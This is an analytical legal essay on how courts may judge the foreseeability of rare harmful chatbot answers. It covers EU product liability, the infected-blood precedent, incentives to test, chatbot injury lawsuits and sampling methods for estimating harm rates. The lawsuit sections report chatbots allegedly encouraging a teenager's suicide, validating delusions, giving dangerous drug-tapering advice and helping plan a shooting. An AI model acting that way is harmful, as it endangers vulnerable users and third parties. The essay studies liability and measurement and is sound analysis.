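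The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces these rules and expressly covers software, including AI. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction to the text changed the start date by a day.

Article 11 of the new directive keeps the development-risk defence but no longer ties it only to what was known at release. It also refers to what was known while the manufacturer controlled the product, and control can include the power to supply updates. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers controls it for as long as anyone uses it. If the chatbot is released in January, researchers publish a method in March that would reveal a defect, and the chatbot injures someone in September, the developer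 may not be able to rely on what was unknown in January.

Countries were supposed to pass laws implementing the directive by 9 December 2026, and several will be late. By about August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith. The German parliament passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Where a country is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

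Countries can also restrict or abolish the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A developer could therefore use the defence in Germany but not in Finland for the same kind of harmful answer from the same model.

### Infected blood

In *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), the High Court in London had to decide whether the defence covers a danger that the producer knows about but cannot detect in individual units. The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions or blood products since March 1988. They did not allege negligence.

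Doctors had known since the 1940s that transfusions could transmit hepatitis. By 1975, they recognised that something other than the hepatitis A and B viruses was infecting patients, but nobody identified the hepatitis C virus until 1988. The first test for it became public in 1989, and Britain began routine screening in September 1991. When the earliest claimants were infected, the blood authorities knew that some bags would infect patients but had no direct way to tell which ones. Some other countries used "surrogate" tests for signs that often accompany infection, such as raised levels of a liver enzyme, but heavy drinking or obesity could also cause these signs.

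The first of the authorities' two main arguments was that the blood was not defective, because the public could not expect them to achieve the impossible. Mr Justice Burton disagreed. He did not accept that patients were expecting "a form of Russian roulette". He held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, since nobody had warned patients otherwise, and that what the authorities could have done to avoid the infection was irrelevant.

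As a fallback, the authorities relied on the development-risk defence, arguing that the "defect" in Article 7(e) was the infection in a particular bag, which science could not then discover. Burton rejected this argument and found for the claimants, holding that the existence of the defect was "clearly generic". Once accessible knowledge shows that a product sometimes has a defect, a producer who keeps supplying it does so at its own risk, even if it cannot tell which units are affected. The defence covers unknown risks, and the authorities' reading would have extended it to known ones.

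The authorities had also overestimated the infection rate by a factor of between 3 and 60. In the late 1980s, their leading expert believed that about 3% of recipients were infected, but screening later showed the true figure to be between 0.05% and 1%. This error made no difference to the defence because, for Burton, knowing that infections occurred was enough, even without an accurate rate or an identified virus.

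Other courts have disagreed about whether the development-risk defence covers known but undetectable defects. Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the defence in 1995 in a case about an exploding mineral-water bottle. But an Amsterdam court accepted it in 1999 for blood infected with HIV, because no test could detect the virus so soon after the donor had caught it. In *Graham Barclay Oysters v Ryan* (2000), the Federal Court of Australia accepted a similar defence for oysters carrying hepatitis A, because the only test destroyed the oyster. Later English judges have criticised Burton's approach to defectiveness, but their criticism does not affect his reading of the development-risk defence. In two cases about artificial hips, in 2016 and 2018, they held that courts may consider whether a producer could have avoided the problem.

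### Is a harmful answer like a bad bag of blood?

The developer of the example chatbot can expect about 100 harmful answers a year but cannot predict which conversations will produce them. On Burton's reasoning, that uncertainty doesn't help the developer, and the low rate probably doesn't either. The chatbot's rate of one in 10 million is 100,000 times lower than the one bad bag in 100 that Burton used as an illustration, but he applied the same reasoning to a defect in one tyre in a million.

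The chatbot's developer has a weaker case than the blood authorities in one respect. Each bag of blood came from a different donor, so testing one revealed nothing about the next, whereas all users of a chatbot normally share the same model, and anyone with access to it can sample from it as often as they like. If the defect is the model's tendency to give a certain kind of harmful answer, researchers can discover it before release, even though they can't predict which conversation it will appear in. The developer can also check an answer before the user sees it, while the blood authorities had no direct test for hepatitis C before 1989. Automated judges make mistakes when checking answers, but the first blood test was also unreliable, catching about 90% of infections of the most common type and only 30% of the others.

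The comparison works less well for deciding whether the product is defective at all. Burton distinguished standard products from non-standard ones, which differ from the rest of the series in the feature that causes the harm. An infected bag was non-standard, which made the decision easy. If the product is the chatbot, it is a standard product, because every copy has the same small risk. A court would then have to decide what level of safety the public may expect, partly by comparing the chatbot with its competitors. If the product is each separate answer, a harmful one looks more like the infected bag. The chatbot is the more natural choice, since the new directive treats software as the product.

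Burton left producers one way to avoid liability for known risks. A product may not be defective if the public fully knows about the risk and accepts it, which he thought would need publicity and probably express warnings. Most people know that chatbots make mistakes, but it is much less clear that they know and accept that a chatbot might encourage a distressed person to commit suicide. A general notice that answers may be wrong is probably too vague to establish that they do.

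The danger also has to be known at the right level of detail. In the blood case, everyone was talking about the same disease. But if a chatbot harmed people in a way that no researcher had thought of, the development-risk defence could still apply, but only until accessible research described the problem.

### The date of a method

What a developer could have found out depends on when the harm occurred:

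| First published | Method | What it allowed a developer to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Rule of three | An upper bound on the harm rate after a clean test |
| 2024 | Wu and Hilton's importance sampling over prompts | How often small models produce a chosen token, down to one in a billion |
| 2025 | Jones and colleagues' extreme-value forecasts | The riskiest prompt in a deployment larger than the test |
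| 2026 | Angell and colleagues' importance sampling over answers | The chance of any harmful answer to a given request, checked to about one in 10,000 |
| 2026 | Williams and colleagues' deployment simulation | Rates of misbehaviour in an unreleased model, down to about one in 200,000 messages |

So a court considering an injury from 2023 should not assume that the developer could have used any of the last four. The injured person might answer that importance sampling and splitting are decades old, and that only their use on language models is new. *Roe* helps the developer somewhat, because dye was not new in 1947 either. But the anaesthetist had a way to detect the danger and didn't know the danger existed, whereas chatbot developers have known about the danger for years but lacked a good way to measure it. So not knowing the exact rate is a more plausible excuse for them than not knowing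 about the risk.

The law sets no fixed date after which a reasonable developer must use a research method. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable, observing that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices. In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), shipyard workers had gone deaf over several decades, and an English judge held their employers liable only for the damage done after 1963, when suitable ear protection was available and the government published a pamphlet about noise. Scientists had known for much longer that noise causes deafness. A court might date the duty to test for rare outputs from the first clear official or industry guidance rather than the first research paper.

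The case for requiring a method is stronger if it costs little and has proved accurate for the harm in question. Plain repeated sampling meets both conditions for moderately rare harms. The experiment by Angell and colleagues took about 3.1 million answers per model, or 0.3% of the example chatbot's yearly traffic. Even the 30 million clean samples needed to bound the rate at one in 10 million would equal only 11 days of traffic, although judging them would cost extra. Importance sampling needs fewer samples, but its accuracy for much rarer dangerous answers is unproven, so a court would struggle to call a developer careless for not using it to estimate a risk of one in a billion.

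The standard can also be higher for the companies that know the most. Under section 12 of the general *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a court considers any knowledge or skill a defendant has beyond that of most others. A company that invented a better test and used it on one model might therefore have to explain why it didn't use the test on the next.

### Is it safer not to look?

A developer that tests for a risk creates a record that can prove it knew about the risk, but failing to test can prove that it was careless. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He finds this especially worrying because society relies largely on developers to discover them.

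The trade-off depends on what a developer can do about the results. Let q₁ be the chance that an injured user wins if the developer tested and found the risk, q₀ the chance if it never tested, and s the share of injuries that a test would allow it to prevent. Leaving aside the cost of the test and the fix, testing reduces the expected damages if

(1 − s) · q₁ < q₀, or s > 1 − q₀/q₁

Suppose injured users would win 80% of cases with a damning test report and 30% without one. Testing saves the company money only if it prevents more than 62.5% of the injuries. If juries also doubled the damages to punish a company that knew about the danger, testing would have to prevent more than 81%.

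Developers therefore have the strongest incentive to stay ignorant of risks that are hard to fix. They have good reason to look for a single dangerous prompt, because they can block it, but less reason to measure a risk spread across millions of prompts, which may be too expensive to fix.

q₀ is probably well below q₁. A plaintiff who complains about a missing test has to prove that a reasonable developer would have run it, that it would have revealed the danger, and that the developer would then have prevented the injury. An internal email about a known danger is much easier to explain to a jury. Wendy Wagner argued similarly in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that chemical manufacturers who do no research deprive victims of the evidence they need to prove that a product caused their illness.

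But the result of a missing test is easier to prove for a chatbot than for a chemical. If the developer has kept the model, an expert with court-ordered access can run the test years later and show what the result would have been. The plaintiff still has to show that the method was available and reasonable at the time. Deleting the model to prevent this would carry legal risks once a lawsuit was likely. Under the new EU directive, courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and they presume that its product was defective if it refuses.

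Not testing also protects a developer less than it seems to, because a court would probably treat the developer as knowing that some harmful answers will occur even if it never measured the rate. If the developer tests, finds a problem and takes sensible precautions, the record is evidence of care, which in a negligence case could bring q₁ below q₀.

Strict liability removes most of the advantage of ignorance. Under *Beshada*, the injured person's chance of winning didn't depend on what the company knew, so q₀ equalled q₁ and any test that prevented injuries reduced the expected damages. The European defence comes close because it depends on what accessible science could have discovered, not on what the producer chose to find out. The gap between q₀ and q₁ remains under American negligence law. Ramakrishnan would narrow it by letting a jury hear a case without further proof of carelessness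 when a model's behaviour closely resembles a serious wrong by a human.

For familiar harms, then, a developer probably faces more legal risk from skipping a test than from running and recording it, especially when the test is as easy as repeated sampling. Liability gives developers the least reason to run open-ended searches for new kinds of failure, although these could reveal the most. It is hard to show that a reasonable developer would have made a particular search, and a successful search turns an unknown risk into a known one. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation that empowers government bodies or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate properly. A legal duty to run a specified test would also make it much easier to prove that a developer had skipped it.

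## What have courts decided about foreseeability in chatbot cases?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a numerical estimate of a language model's tail risk. In the most direct ruling on foreseeability in a chatbot injury case, a federal judge in Florida held in May 2025 that a mother had adequately alleged a foreseeable risk. The case settled before she had to prove it. Most of the other suits are still at an early stage.

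| What the case is about | Latest reported ruling | What the ruling decided about foreseeability |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide of a 14-year-old Character.AI user | Most claims could proceed, May 2025 (since settled) | The alleged risk was enough to create a duty |
| False accusation against a radio host | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 | A model's errors don't automatically make its developer liable |
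| Delusions and suicides among ChatGPT users (12 California suits) | One court to manage them together, February 2026 | Nothing |
| Murder of a woman by her son, a ChatGPT user, who then killed himself | Federal case can continue alongside a state one, 2026 | Nothing |
| Florida State University shooting | None | Nothing |
| Tumbler Ridge school shooting | OpenAI cannot keep quoted chats secret, December 2026 | Nothing |

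### A boy and a fictional queen

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. He found it five days later and asked a character from *Game of Thrones* what she would say if he could come home right now. The reply was "please do my sweet king", and he shot himself moments later.

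In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered motions to dismiss from Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim. Judge Anne Conway therefore made no finding about what the companies knew.

The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Florida law ordinarily imposes a duty to prevent a person's suicide only on those who have custody or control of that person. Garcia admitted that nobody had physical custody of her son but argued that control over the app was enough. Conway pointed out that Garcia had cited no authority for this.

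Garcia won on a broader rule from *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), under which a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and the defendant can control that risk. Conway held that Garcia met this test by repeatedly alleging that the defendants knew of the app's dangers and released it anyway. Garcia did not have to show that anyone could have predicted the specific reply or death. Conway set no minimum probability, and a low harm rate alone would probably not have defeated the claim at this stage.

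Much of the alleged knowledge came from Google, where the founders had worked. Garcia alleged that Google had refused to release their earlier chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 because of Google's safety and fairness policies. She also alleged that Google employees had worried users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text, and that internal reports had revealed LaMDA's defects. Conway held that these allegations could support an inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product, which is a requirement for an aiding and abetting claim. So a company's internal research can support a claim against it even when another company released the product. The order describes warnings about a type of danger but gives no failure rates.

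Garcia described the harm as the predictable effect of a known pattern in the app's design on a vulnerable child, not as a rare sample. The closest she came to giving a frequency was alleging that "many if not most" characters insisted they were real people when asked, which anyone could have checked by asking a sample of them. The chatbot's last reply is much harder to test for. A judge model given only those five words would probably rate them harmless, so a harm rate computed from single answers would not count them.

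Conway did not decide whether the companies had been careless or whether the app had caused the death. She treated Character.AI as a product only for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, and not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was also "not prepared to hold" that a model's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. In its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis of that issue cursory. If a higher court had agreed with FIRE, it might have ended the case no matter how foreseeable the death was.

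The parties settled on January 7, 2026, according to the website swspeech.pages.dev, so no higher court had to decide. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman had suggested that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope.

### An accusation that ChatGPT invented

A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint in a lawsuit. As Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains, the summary falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host with no connection to the case, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and on May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial. Unlike Conway, she ruled on evidence as well as allegations.

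Cason held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the summary as fact. According to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), she noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it sometimes gives inaccurate information. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that Walters also failed to prove actual malice (knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility) and admitted that the summary had not harmed him.

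OpenAI could hardly have called false answers unforeseeable, since its own product carried a warning about them, so it argued that it had taken care. Its lawyers at Gibson Dunn say they showed that OpenAI was not even negligent, because it leads the industry in reducing such errors and makes great efforts to warn users about the rest. Goldman reports in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the court rejected the idea that a developer is automatically liable for everything its model makes up. A developer's knowledge that some answers will be false is therefore not enough to prove fault.

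In Gibson Dunn's summary, the argument relies on effort and warnings and includes no measured error rate. Goldman objects that appeals to industry standards lead to expensive disputes about what the industry is and what its standards are. Comparing error rates across models could help settle such a dispute, but would not show what rate is acceptable.

The false accusation fit a known pattern, but nobody could have predicted that ChatGPT would accuse this man of this crime. The warnings helped OpenAI so much because defamation depends on what a reader believes. *Walters* is therefore a weak precedent for the injury suits, where a notice that answers may be wrong would do little to protect a suicidal user who wants encouragement or the victims of a user who wants to hurt people.

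### Similar complaints about one model

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The proceeding is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), JCCP No. 5431. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves.

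Coordination means that one court manages the cases together because they raise common questions. It doesn't decide duty or foreseeability, and there seems to have been no ruling on the merits since. *Case Update*, from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says the suits arise from one model, GPT-4o. The suits therefore combine claims about a known pattern and about predictable responses to vulnerable users.

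Similar complaints about the same model make it harder to dismiss each injury as a fluke. But nobody can calculate a harm rate from 12 lawsuits without knowing how many similar conversations took place and how many injured people never sued.

Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general announced their own suits that same week, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

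A suit over the death of a woman with epilepsy may come closer to alleging a rare output. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that, according to her parents, ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. Sampling many responses to the same request could show whether such an answer is rare or normal, which would be useful to either side.

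The murder-suicide case raises a narrower question about what OpenAI knew. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. Both suits describe a predictable response to a visibly delusional user. His estate's lawyers at Hagens Berman also allege that OpenAI knowingly bypassed safety measures before releasing GPT-4o. That allegation concerns how the company prepared the model, not how often it failed.

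OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state case, and he refused. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, he reasoned that a failure to warn depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. He was only deciding whether the two cases overlapped. Still, if other judges take the same view, a developer's tests of whether its model encourages suicide might not prove that the developer knew the model could encourage a murder.

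### What OpenAI could have known about two shooters

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, ChatGPT advised the suspect, Phoenix Ikner, on guns, ammunition, and the place and time that would endanger the most people. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026, and others have sued since, including a survivor in August (Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

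In a public statement, Joshi said that OpenAI "knew this would happen" because it had happened before. Her complaint, as quoted in LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), alleges more specifically that the company "should have realized" that the combination of Ikner's inputs would lead to mass casualties.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have known what this particular shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The court does not appear to have ruled. If it applies the same Florida rule as Conway, the plaintiffs can argue that a foreseeable zone of risk is enough for a duty, though they would still have to prove proximate cause.

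Neither side's argument depends on the answers being rare. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual responses available from many public sources and had not encouraged illegal activity. If so, it would probably give most of these answers to anyone who asked, and a judge model rating each one separately might flag none of them. The danger Joshi alleges comes from the answers in combination, so a relevant test would have to score whole conversations.

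In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the plaintiffs say that OpenAI did know about the individual user. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in British Columbia and then herself. OpenAI had banned her account the previous June, after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that staff debated alerting the police but decided against it, and that she later opened a second account. The New York Times (2026) reports that victims and their families filed seven suits in April and 30 more around the start of September. The province sued in October.

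The plaintiffs allege a "conscious decision not to warn authorities" (quoted in Claims Journal, 2026). An earlier claim in a Canadian court alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of long-range planning for the attack, according to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*. Both claims concern whether OpenAI could have foreseen one person's crime from her own messages. Estimating how often ChatGPT gives harmful answers would not settle that question. The share of users with similar messages who go on to attack somebody would be more relevant, but nobody in the litigation appears to have offered that number.

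OpenAI argued in September that the cases belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). It also argues that it had no duty to call the police. In most American states, a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person must take steps to protect that person. OpenAI denies having any such duty. Lawfare suggests that the principle could extend to new relationships, possibly including those between AI companies and users they determine are dangerous. Even then, the plaintiffs might have to show that Van Rootselaar had threatened somebody identifiable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized for not alerting the police, but his apology does not prove that the company could have foreseen the attack.

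The plaintiffs also blame ChatGPT's answers, alleging that updates in fall 2025 made it easier for Van Rootselaar to get violent content. OpenAI replies that she complained about the newer versions, said she would switch to another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by over 90%. Running her prompts on the versions from before and after the updates would test the allegation more directly.

OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures are the closest that either side seems to have come to a measured rate, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of dangerous requests that ChatGPT answered. If ChatGPT refused 99% of her dangerous requests, 1,800 refusals would imply about 18 dangerous answers, and if it refused 90%, about 200. If each request had a one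 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, 1,800 independent requests would have about an 83% chance of producing at least one.

The refusals are evidence of OpenAI's precautions, but they also help the plaintiffs by suggesting that one person's requests repeatedly triggered the safeguards. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the chats quoted in the court papers, except for weapons instructions and references to third parties. The parties still have to negotiate over the complete logs, which would let experts count the dangerous requests that ChatGPT answered as well as those it refused, although the resulting failure rate would be for one unusually persistent user.

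## Which estimate answers which legal question?

The elements of a lawsuit over a chatbot's answer call for different estimates, and an accurate estimate of the wrong quantity may prove nothing. The main pairings are:

| Legal question | Estimate that bears on it | How to get it | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty: did the chatbot create a foreseeable risk to people like the plaintiff? | Harmful outputs to expect in a year, to the nearest power of ten | Repeated sampling of typical prompts, multiplied by traffic | Whether the state's law imposes a duty |
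| Breach: should the developer have taken another precaution? | Population harm rate with and without the precaution | Deployment simulation, or per-prompt harm probabilities weighted by traffic | How many outputs injure someone, how badly, and what the precaution costs |
| Type of harm: was this kind of injury among the foreseeable risks? | How often each kind of harmful output occurs | Sorting the outputs from simulation and red-teaming into kinds | How broadly the court will describe the kind |
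| Constructive knowledge: would reasonable inquiry have revealed the risk? | The chance that a test available at the time would have found it | Running that test on the preserved model | Whether a reasonable developer would have run it |
| Warning: should the developer have warned about this use? | Average harm probability across ordinary wordings of the request | Repeated sampling, or importance sampling if the harm is too rare for that | Whether the user would have followed the warning |

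Duty requires the least precise estimate. Where a generalized risk is enough, as in Florida, it hardly matters whether the developer should have expected 10 harmful outputs a year or 1,000. For autonomous AI agents, Abungu proposes that courts accept at the duty stage that physical injury from misalignment, malfunction or misuse is foreseeable, so a plaintiff would need no estimate. Abungu argues that developers make agents unpredictable by preferring performance to interpretability, and should not benefit from that unpredictability. Breach requires a much more precise estimate because the court has to compare the risk with the cost of reducing it.

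### A blood thinner and a tooth

Suppose a woman who takes a blood thinner asks the example chatbot whether to stop taking it before having a tooth removed. The chatbot tells her to stop for two weeks. She does, and a clot causes a stroke.

The case is invented, but people have filed similar ones. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) covers the suit by the family of the woman with epilepsy. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes a July 2026 suit by Scott Winters, who alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism nearly killed him. Both suits accuse OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license. That accusation seems to depend more on what ChatGPT does than on how often its medical advice is wrong.

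The woman's expert would work in this order:

1. Obtain the model version, the decoder settings and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) from the day of the conversation.
2. Replay the conversation many times and estimate the per-prompt harm probability.
3. Estimate how often other users get the same kind of answer.
4. Work out what a test available at release would have found, and what it would have cost.

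A court might disregard a replay run on the wrong version of a model. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London had to decide whether versions of an image generator, Stable Diffusion, put Getty's watermarks on users' pictures. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disregarded one picture because it came from a pre-release version and the company had worked on removing watermarks before releasing the finished model. She also refused to count pictures that might have come from a version outside the case.

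### Four bad answers in 10,000

The expert keeps everything up to the woman's last message fixed and has the model answer it 10,000 times. A judge model screens the answers, and doctors check the ones it flags. If they confirm four dangerous answers, the per-prompt harm probability is about 4 in 10,000, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 10.2 in 10,000.

The replay shows how unusual the chatbot's answer was. The log of her conversation is enough to prove that the chatbot gave it. The developer can argue that 9,996 good answers make hers a fluke. She can reply that one in 2,500 is a high rate for a question that thousands of people ask.

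If all 10,000 answers had been safe, she might have been unlucky. The replay could also have differed from the real product in an important way, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation, where differences in software caused most of the largest errors. The expert could use importance sampling to estimate a lower probability, but would need access to the model's parameters.

The result also treats the earlier part of the conversation as given. If the chatbot had already told her that dentists often ask patients to stop blood thinners, that may have made the dangerous answer much more likely. To measure the risk from her first message onwards, the expert would have to simulate her messages too. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts, but they were forecasting rates across many users, and a single conversation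 could be different.

### From one patient to all of them

To get from her prompt to a population harm rate, the expert needs to know what other people ask. Suppose the developer's logs show that one conversation in 100,000, or 10,000 a year, is about stopping a blood thinner before a procedure. The expert takes 500 of them at random and samples 200 answers to each. If 100 of the 100,000 answers are dangerous, the average harm probability is one in 1,000, and the chatbot gives about 10 such answers a year. That is one in 100 million conversations, and a tenth of the chatbot's 100 harmful outputs a year.

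This estimate is less certain than you might expect from 100,000 answers. If 60 of the dangerous answers came from just three questions, another 500 questions might include ten like those three, or none. Collecting more answers to the same questions wouldn't make the estimate much more certain.

Dangerous answers are too rare for the simpler method of counting them in the logs. Music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics have already fought with it over how many of Claude's conversations they could see. The magistrate judge (van Keulen, 2025) ordered Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant sample" and barred it from later denying that the sample was representative. Both sides accepted a 95% confidence level and, for the calculation, a prevalence of 0.006%, but they disagreed about the margin of error relative to the estimate. The publishers wanted 5%, which by their calculation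 in the *Joint Discovery Submission re sampling protocol* (2025) required 24.5 million records. Anthropic proposed 25% and 1 million records.

In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the judge questioned both experts and settled on about 11.3%, which required 5 million pairs of prompts and outputs. For rare events, the relative margin depends almost entirely on k, the number of relevant records in the sample:

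margin ≈ 1.96 / √k

At 0.006%, 5 million records should include about 300 relevant ones, which gives a 95% margin of error of 1.96/√300, or 11.3% of the estimate. Finding 300 dangerous blood-thinner answers would take 30 billion conversations, or 30 years of the example chatbot's traffic. The logs are therefore useful for finding blood-thinner questions, and replaying those questions through the chatbot measures how often its answers are dangerous. A random sample of 5 million conversations would include only about 50 of these questions, and a keyword search would find more.

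All this depends on the logs still existing. Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026) reports a July order in litigation over lyrics. The order covers randomly selected records from two periods, plus any others from those periods that contain certain terms. A judge in an injury case could issue a similar order with drug names as the terms.

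In the expert's figures, the expected rate of injury also depends on how broadly the harm is described. If one dangerous answer in 100 injures somebody, the developer should expect one injury from stopping blood thinners every ten years. Suppose also that 60 of the chatbot's 100 harmful outputs a year are bad medical advice of some sort. At the same injury rate, the developer should expect an injury from bad medical advice about every 20 months. Statistics can't settle which description the court should use.

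### What the developer could have found

A general test of 10,000 random conversations before release would have had about a 90% chance of including no question about stopping a blood thinner. A targeted test that sampled 1,000 answers to each of 100 such questions would have been expected to produce about 100 dangerous answers, given an average harm probability of one in 1,000.

If generating and screening an answer costs one cent, the judge model wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, and a doctor charges $10 to check each flag, then the 100,000 answers cost $1,000 and checking about 1,100 flags costs $11,000. At about $12,000, the test is cheap, and it uses only repeated sampling, so the developer couldn't argue that no suitable method existed.

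However, the expert knows to test blood thinners only because a woman had a stroke. Before release, a developer would have had to consider other medicines too. Running the same test on 200 topics would cost about $2.4 million if each had a similar harm rate. A shallower test, with 1,000 answers on each topic, would cost about $24,000 and still have a 63% chance of producing at least one dangerous blood-thinner answer, if the answers were independent. So the shallower test would more likely than not have revealed the problem, if the judge model caught the dangerous answers.

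She would still have to prove that a reasonable developer would have run the test and that a fix would have prevented her stroke. The first point would matter less under Ramakrishnan's proposal, which also covers models that clearly violate legitimate expectations of safe performance. Her case could then reach the jury without the test, though she could use it as extra evidence or the developer could use it in its defence.

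### Why the expert should keep every answer

An expert could also reword the question until the chatbot gave a dangerous answer. This would prove that the chatbot can give such an answer, but not that it often does. Getty's evidence had this weakness, as the person who wrote many of its test prompts accepted that she was only interested in getting watermarks to appear. Stability's expert called the experiments "a proof of existence", and both sides' experts agreed that her prompts probably overstated how common watermarks were. Getty's expert accepted that someone could have studied the probability, but nobody had.

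Getty argued that it did not have to prove any particular probability, but both sides accepted that the test prompts mattered only if they represented real use. Many were long captions copied from Getty's website. In a sample of 10,000 real prompts, the only match of at least five words was "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anybody might type. Getty had better evidence from the public for some earlier versions, including a user who asked for a "photo of two girls hugging" and got a watermark. For two later versions, 2,600 attempts with purpose-made prompts produced no watermarks, although further experiments produced a few.

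The publishers in the American case planned for investigators to testify that they had gotten lyrics from Claude with prompts that "anyone could do". Anthropic wanted to see the prompts that had failed. The judge at first refused because lawyers' case preparations are normally confidential, but by November 2025 she had ordered the publishers to disclose how many prompts had produced lyrics and how many had not, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025).

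In December she went further and ordered the publishers to hand over every prompt that investigators and client witnesses had tried since the suit began, successful or not. Prompts the lawyers had tried themselves stayed confidential. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026) quotes her reasoning that if the publishers were "supplying the numerator", Anthropic could discover "the denominator". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) agrees with the ruling, because an investigator who succeeds with 1% of prompts proves much less than one who succeeds with all of them.

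By the same reasoning, if the woman's expert in the blood-thinner case shows jurors the four dangerous answers, the developer should be allowed to show them the other 9,996.

### Is a $2 million filter worth it?

To prove breach, she has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Suppose it could have added a filter that halves the harm rate and costs $2 million a year. The Hand formula compares this cost with the injuries the filter would prevent. For the example chatbot, assume that one harmful output in 100 injures somebody, and that an average injury costs $10 million:

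100 harmful outputs × 1/100 × $10 million = $10 million a year

Halving the risk saves $5 million, which is more than the filter's $2 million cost, so the developer is negligent if it leaves the filter out. The cost should be compared with the $5 million saved, not the whole $10 million. Under the formula, leaving out a $7 million filter would not be negligent, because the filter would cost more than the harm it prevents.

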